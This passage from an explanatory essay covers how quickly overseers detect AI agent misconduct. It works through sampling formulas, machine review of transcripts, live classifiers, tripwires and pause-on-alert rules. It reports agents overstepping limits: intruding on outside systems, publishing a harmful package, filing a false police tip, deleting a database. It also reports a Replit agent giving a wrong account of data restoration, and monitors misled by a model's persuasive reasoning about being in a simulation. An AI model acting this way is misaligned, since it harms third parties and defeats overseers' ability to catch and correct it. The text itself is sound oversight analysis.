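People may learn that something happened long before they learn why. On 30 July Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The incidents were detected in July, but a company that accepted the first explanation might have fixed the test without addressing the model's behaviour.

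A user who is present gets an explanation sooner, though it may be wrong. Lemkin, who had a similar problem on a smaller scale, could question Replit's agent immediately, but its answer about restoring the data was wrong.

### What a random sample can catch

Few people can read everything an agent does, so many overseers read a sample. Before its July review, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

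Suppose an overseer reviews a random share s of all runs, and an unwanted behaviour occurs in k of them. The chance that the sample misses any one of these runs is 1 − s, and the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − s) multiplied by itself k times. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With a 1% sample, a behaviour has to occur 69 times before the overseer has an even chance of having seen it.

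| Share of runs reviewed | Chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once | Occurrences for an even chance | Occurrences for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 10% | 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

How long it takes to notice a problem by sampling runs depends on how often the agent misbehaves. If the workshop's agent sends one bad reply a day, reviewing 1% of its runs takes 69 days to give an even chance of catching one. If it sends one a week, that takes about 16 months. Reviewing 10% of the runs would shorten the 16 months to seven weeks. At a minute per run, this would take the owner about 29 hours a year, compared with 292 hours for reviewing every run.

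Sampling is a good way to detect behaviour that an agent repeats often, but it can easily miss a single serious mistake. If Claude sent only one false tip, a random 1% sample had a one in 100 chance of including it. The three incidents Anthropic found in July involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

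Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the reader recognises the behaviour. If the reader recognises it with probability r, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − s × r)^k

If reviewers check a 1% sample and recognise the behaviour in only half of the occurrences they see (r = 0.5), it must occur 139 times, rather than 69, to have an even chance of being noticed. For the police tip, r may have been low, since the instructions did not forbid what the model did.

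The formula also holds only if every run could end up in the sample. Anthropic's first search left out a batch of transcripts, so for that batch s was zero, which makes P zero however often the behaviour occurs. An overseer therefore has to count the runs that should exist and compare that number with the number available for review. This is easier for a scheduled job, because the schedule gives the expected number. For tests that many teams launch at different times, somebody has to compile the list.

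A targeted sample can catch much more harmful behaviour than a random one. If the log records how many changes each run made, the workshop's owner can read the seven or so runs a week in which the agent acted, which will include any harmful email it sent. In seven runs picked at random, the agent would usually have done nothing. The targeted sample would still miss harmful omissions, such as the agent reading about a cancelled delivery and ignoring it, so it should also include a few runs in which the agent did nothing.

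### Reading every transcript by machine

After finding the January intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not have done this, because even at one minute per transcript, the 9.2 million alone would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work for one person. The transcripts of the four incidents each covered between about 10 and 34 hours of an agent's activity.

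Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number. A search that detects 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that detects half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like, so it may have been better at finding them than at finding something unfamiliar.

AI agents that review transcripts also make mistakes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face incident, using about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three outside researchers say they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", and that their data left out a small part of the relevant activity.

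An agent's reasoning can also mislead the program that monitors it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run on past incidents. The monitors missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published the harmful package. The model had written so persuasively about being in a simulation that the monitors concluded there was no real harm.

In another Anthropic experiment, researchers showed separate copies of the same model one tool result at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A second monitor that sees the agent's actions and their results but not its reasoning might therefore catch what the first one misses, though it would lack context and probably raise more false alarms. The workshop owner could likewise read the email before the agent's note that "the supplier's change is routine",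 since the note may put them at ease.

### Checking an action before it happens

Any review after the fact leaves time for harm. A real-time classifier is a program that judges an agent's activity while a run is in progress. Anthropic built one in August for its internal tests, to detect attempts to leave the test environment and unexpected access to the internet. When it flags an action, three things follow, according to Anthropic:

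1. It blocks the tool call before the call runs.
2. It ends the task.
3. It alerts a person.

This nearly eliminates the wait for a reader, because the classifier reads the proposed action before it takes effect. The third wait remains, since someone still has to work out whether the agent was misbehaving or the classifier was wrong, and whether other runs show the same problem.

Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the incidents it had already found. The new live monitors, which it built after it knew what had gone wrong, caught these behaviours reliably. The cybersecurity filter it ships with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three July incidents, and the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. Such tests can show that a safeguard catches known failures, but not how well it would handle a new kind.

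OpenAI uses monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and similar behaviour. It previously used them mostly on its staff's programming agents, but now also uses them when training and testing its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

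The last rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert pauses the test unless staff can show that there is no problem. If everything works as planned, the test pauses about an hour after a severe signal. OpenAI estimates that the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

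The rule still depends on how people judge what they are shown. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which left the exercises in use too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Alert fatigue makes mistaken dismissals more likely.

A tripwire avoids some of this doubt. It is something no legitimate task would touch, such as a fake password in a folder, so any use of it is a strong sign of trouble. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automatic tests of whether its alarms work. In the workshop, the owner could add an invented supplier to the address book. An email from the agent to that address would need little interpretation, but the tripwire would not reveal a bad reply to a real supplier.

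Both companies also reduced what their agents could reach. After the false tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It then switched off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to The Straits Times. It now recommends that outside organisations testing its models state what is in scope and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Clear limits help the agent, and they also give the monitor a rule to check actions against.

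Automatic stopping is more disruptive when no one is there to restart the work. If a classifier wrongly stopped one in every thousand harmless runs, it would stop the workshop's agent 17 or 18 times a year. A programmer at a keyboard would notice and continue within a minute, but the workshop's owner might find on Monday that the inbox check had been off since Saturday night, with a dozen emails waiting. Stopping only the current run and letting the next start on time would limit the disruption, but a real fault could then recur half an hour later.

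### Whether the trigger makes a difference

Of the seven incidents in the first table, only MJ Rathbun's attack was probably started by a timer. It provides little evidence of how long an ambient agent's mistakes go unnoticed, because the agent itself posted the link that alerted its target, and it is not known when the operator found out.

The tests at Anthropic and OpenAI weaken one argument for invoked agents, that the person who asked for the work will come back and look at the result. This shortens the delay only if the damage is visible in the result. People at both companies wanted the results of these tests, but a test result is mainly a score, and a score doesn't show that an agent entered somebody else's system on the way. By contrast, Lemkin noticed the deletion because he was using the database.

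To isolate the effect of the trigger, researchers would have to run the same agent with the same tasks, tools, permissions and memory, starting half of the runs with a person's request and half with a timer. In each half, somebody would watch some runs but not others. The researchers would plant the same mistakes in all four groups and measure how long people took to notice them. Without watched timer runs and unwatched request runs, they could not tell the effect of the trigger from the effect of being watched. The incidents cannot replace this experiment because they differ in almost everything else, including the model, the task, the number of agents and the people responsible. Anthropic gives a similar warning about comparing the models in its three July incidents, which were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

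A well-run ambient agent could still do better than an unattended invoked one, because its owner can schedule the review along with the work. If the workshop's software sends a list of the agent's actions at 08:00 every day, and the owner reads it at once, no action waits more than 24 hours for a reader. The average wait is 12 hours if the actions are spread evenly over the day. The reply at 02:31 on Sunday would wait about five and a half hours, leaving four days to call the supplier. The software should compile the list from the tool calls, because a summary by the agent might leave out the reply as too routine.

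A person who hands an agent a long job on Friday evening has no such limit unless they set one. They may look on Saturday, or open the finished document on Monday and never check what the agent did to produce it. They could ask for the same list of actions, but they would have to remember to do so for each job, while the workshop's owner decides once.

The daily list guarantees that the record arrives, but not that anyone will notice a problem in it. An owner can measure the workshop's detection delay by running a drill. For example, they could ask a friend to send the agent a harmless but clearly unreasonable request, such as moving a fictitious delivery by three weeks, without telling the bookkeeper who reads the list. If the agent agrees, the detection delay is the time until the bookkeeper objects. If the bookkeeper opens the list every morning and says nothing for a month, the workshop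 has the same problem that OpenAI had on 27 June.
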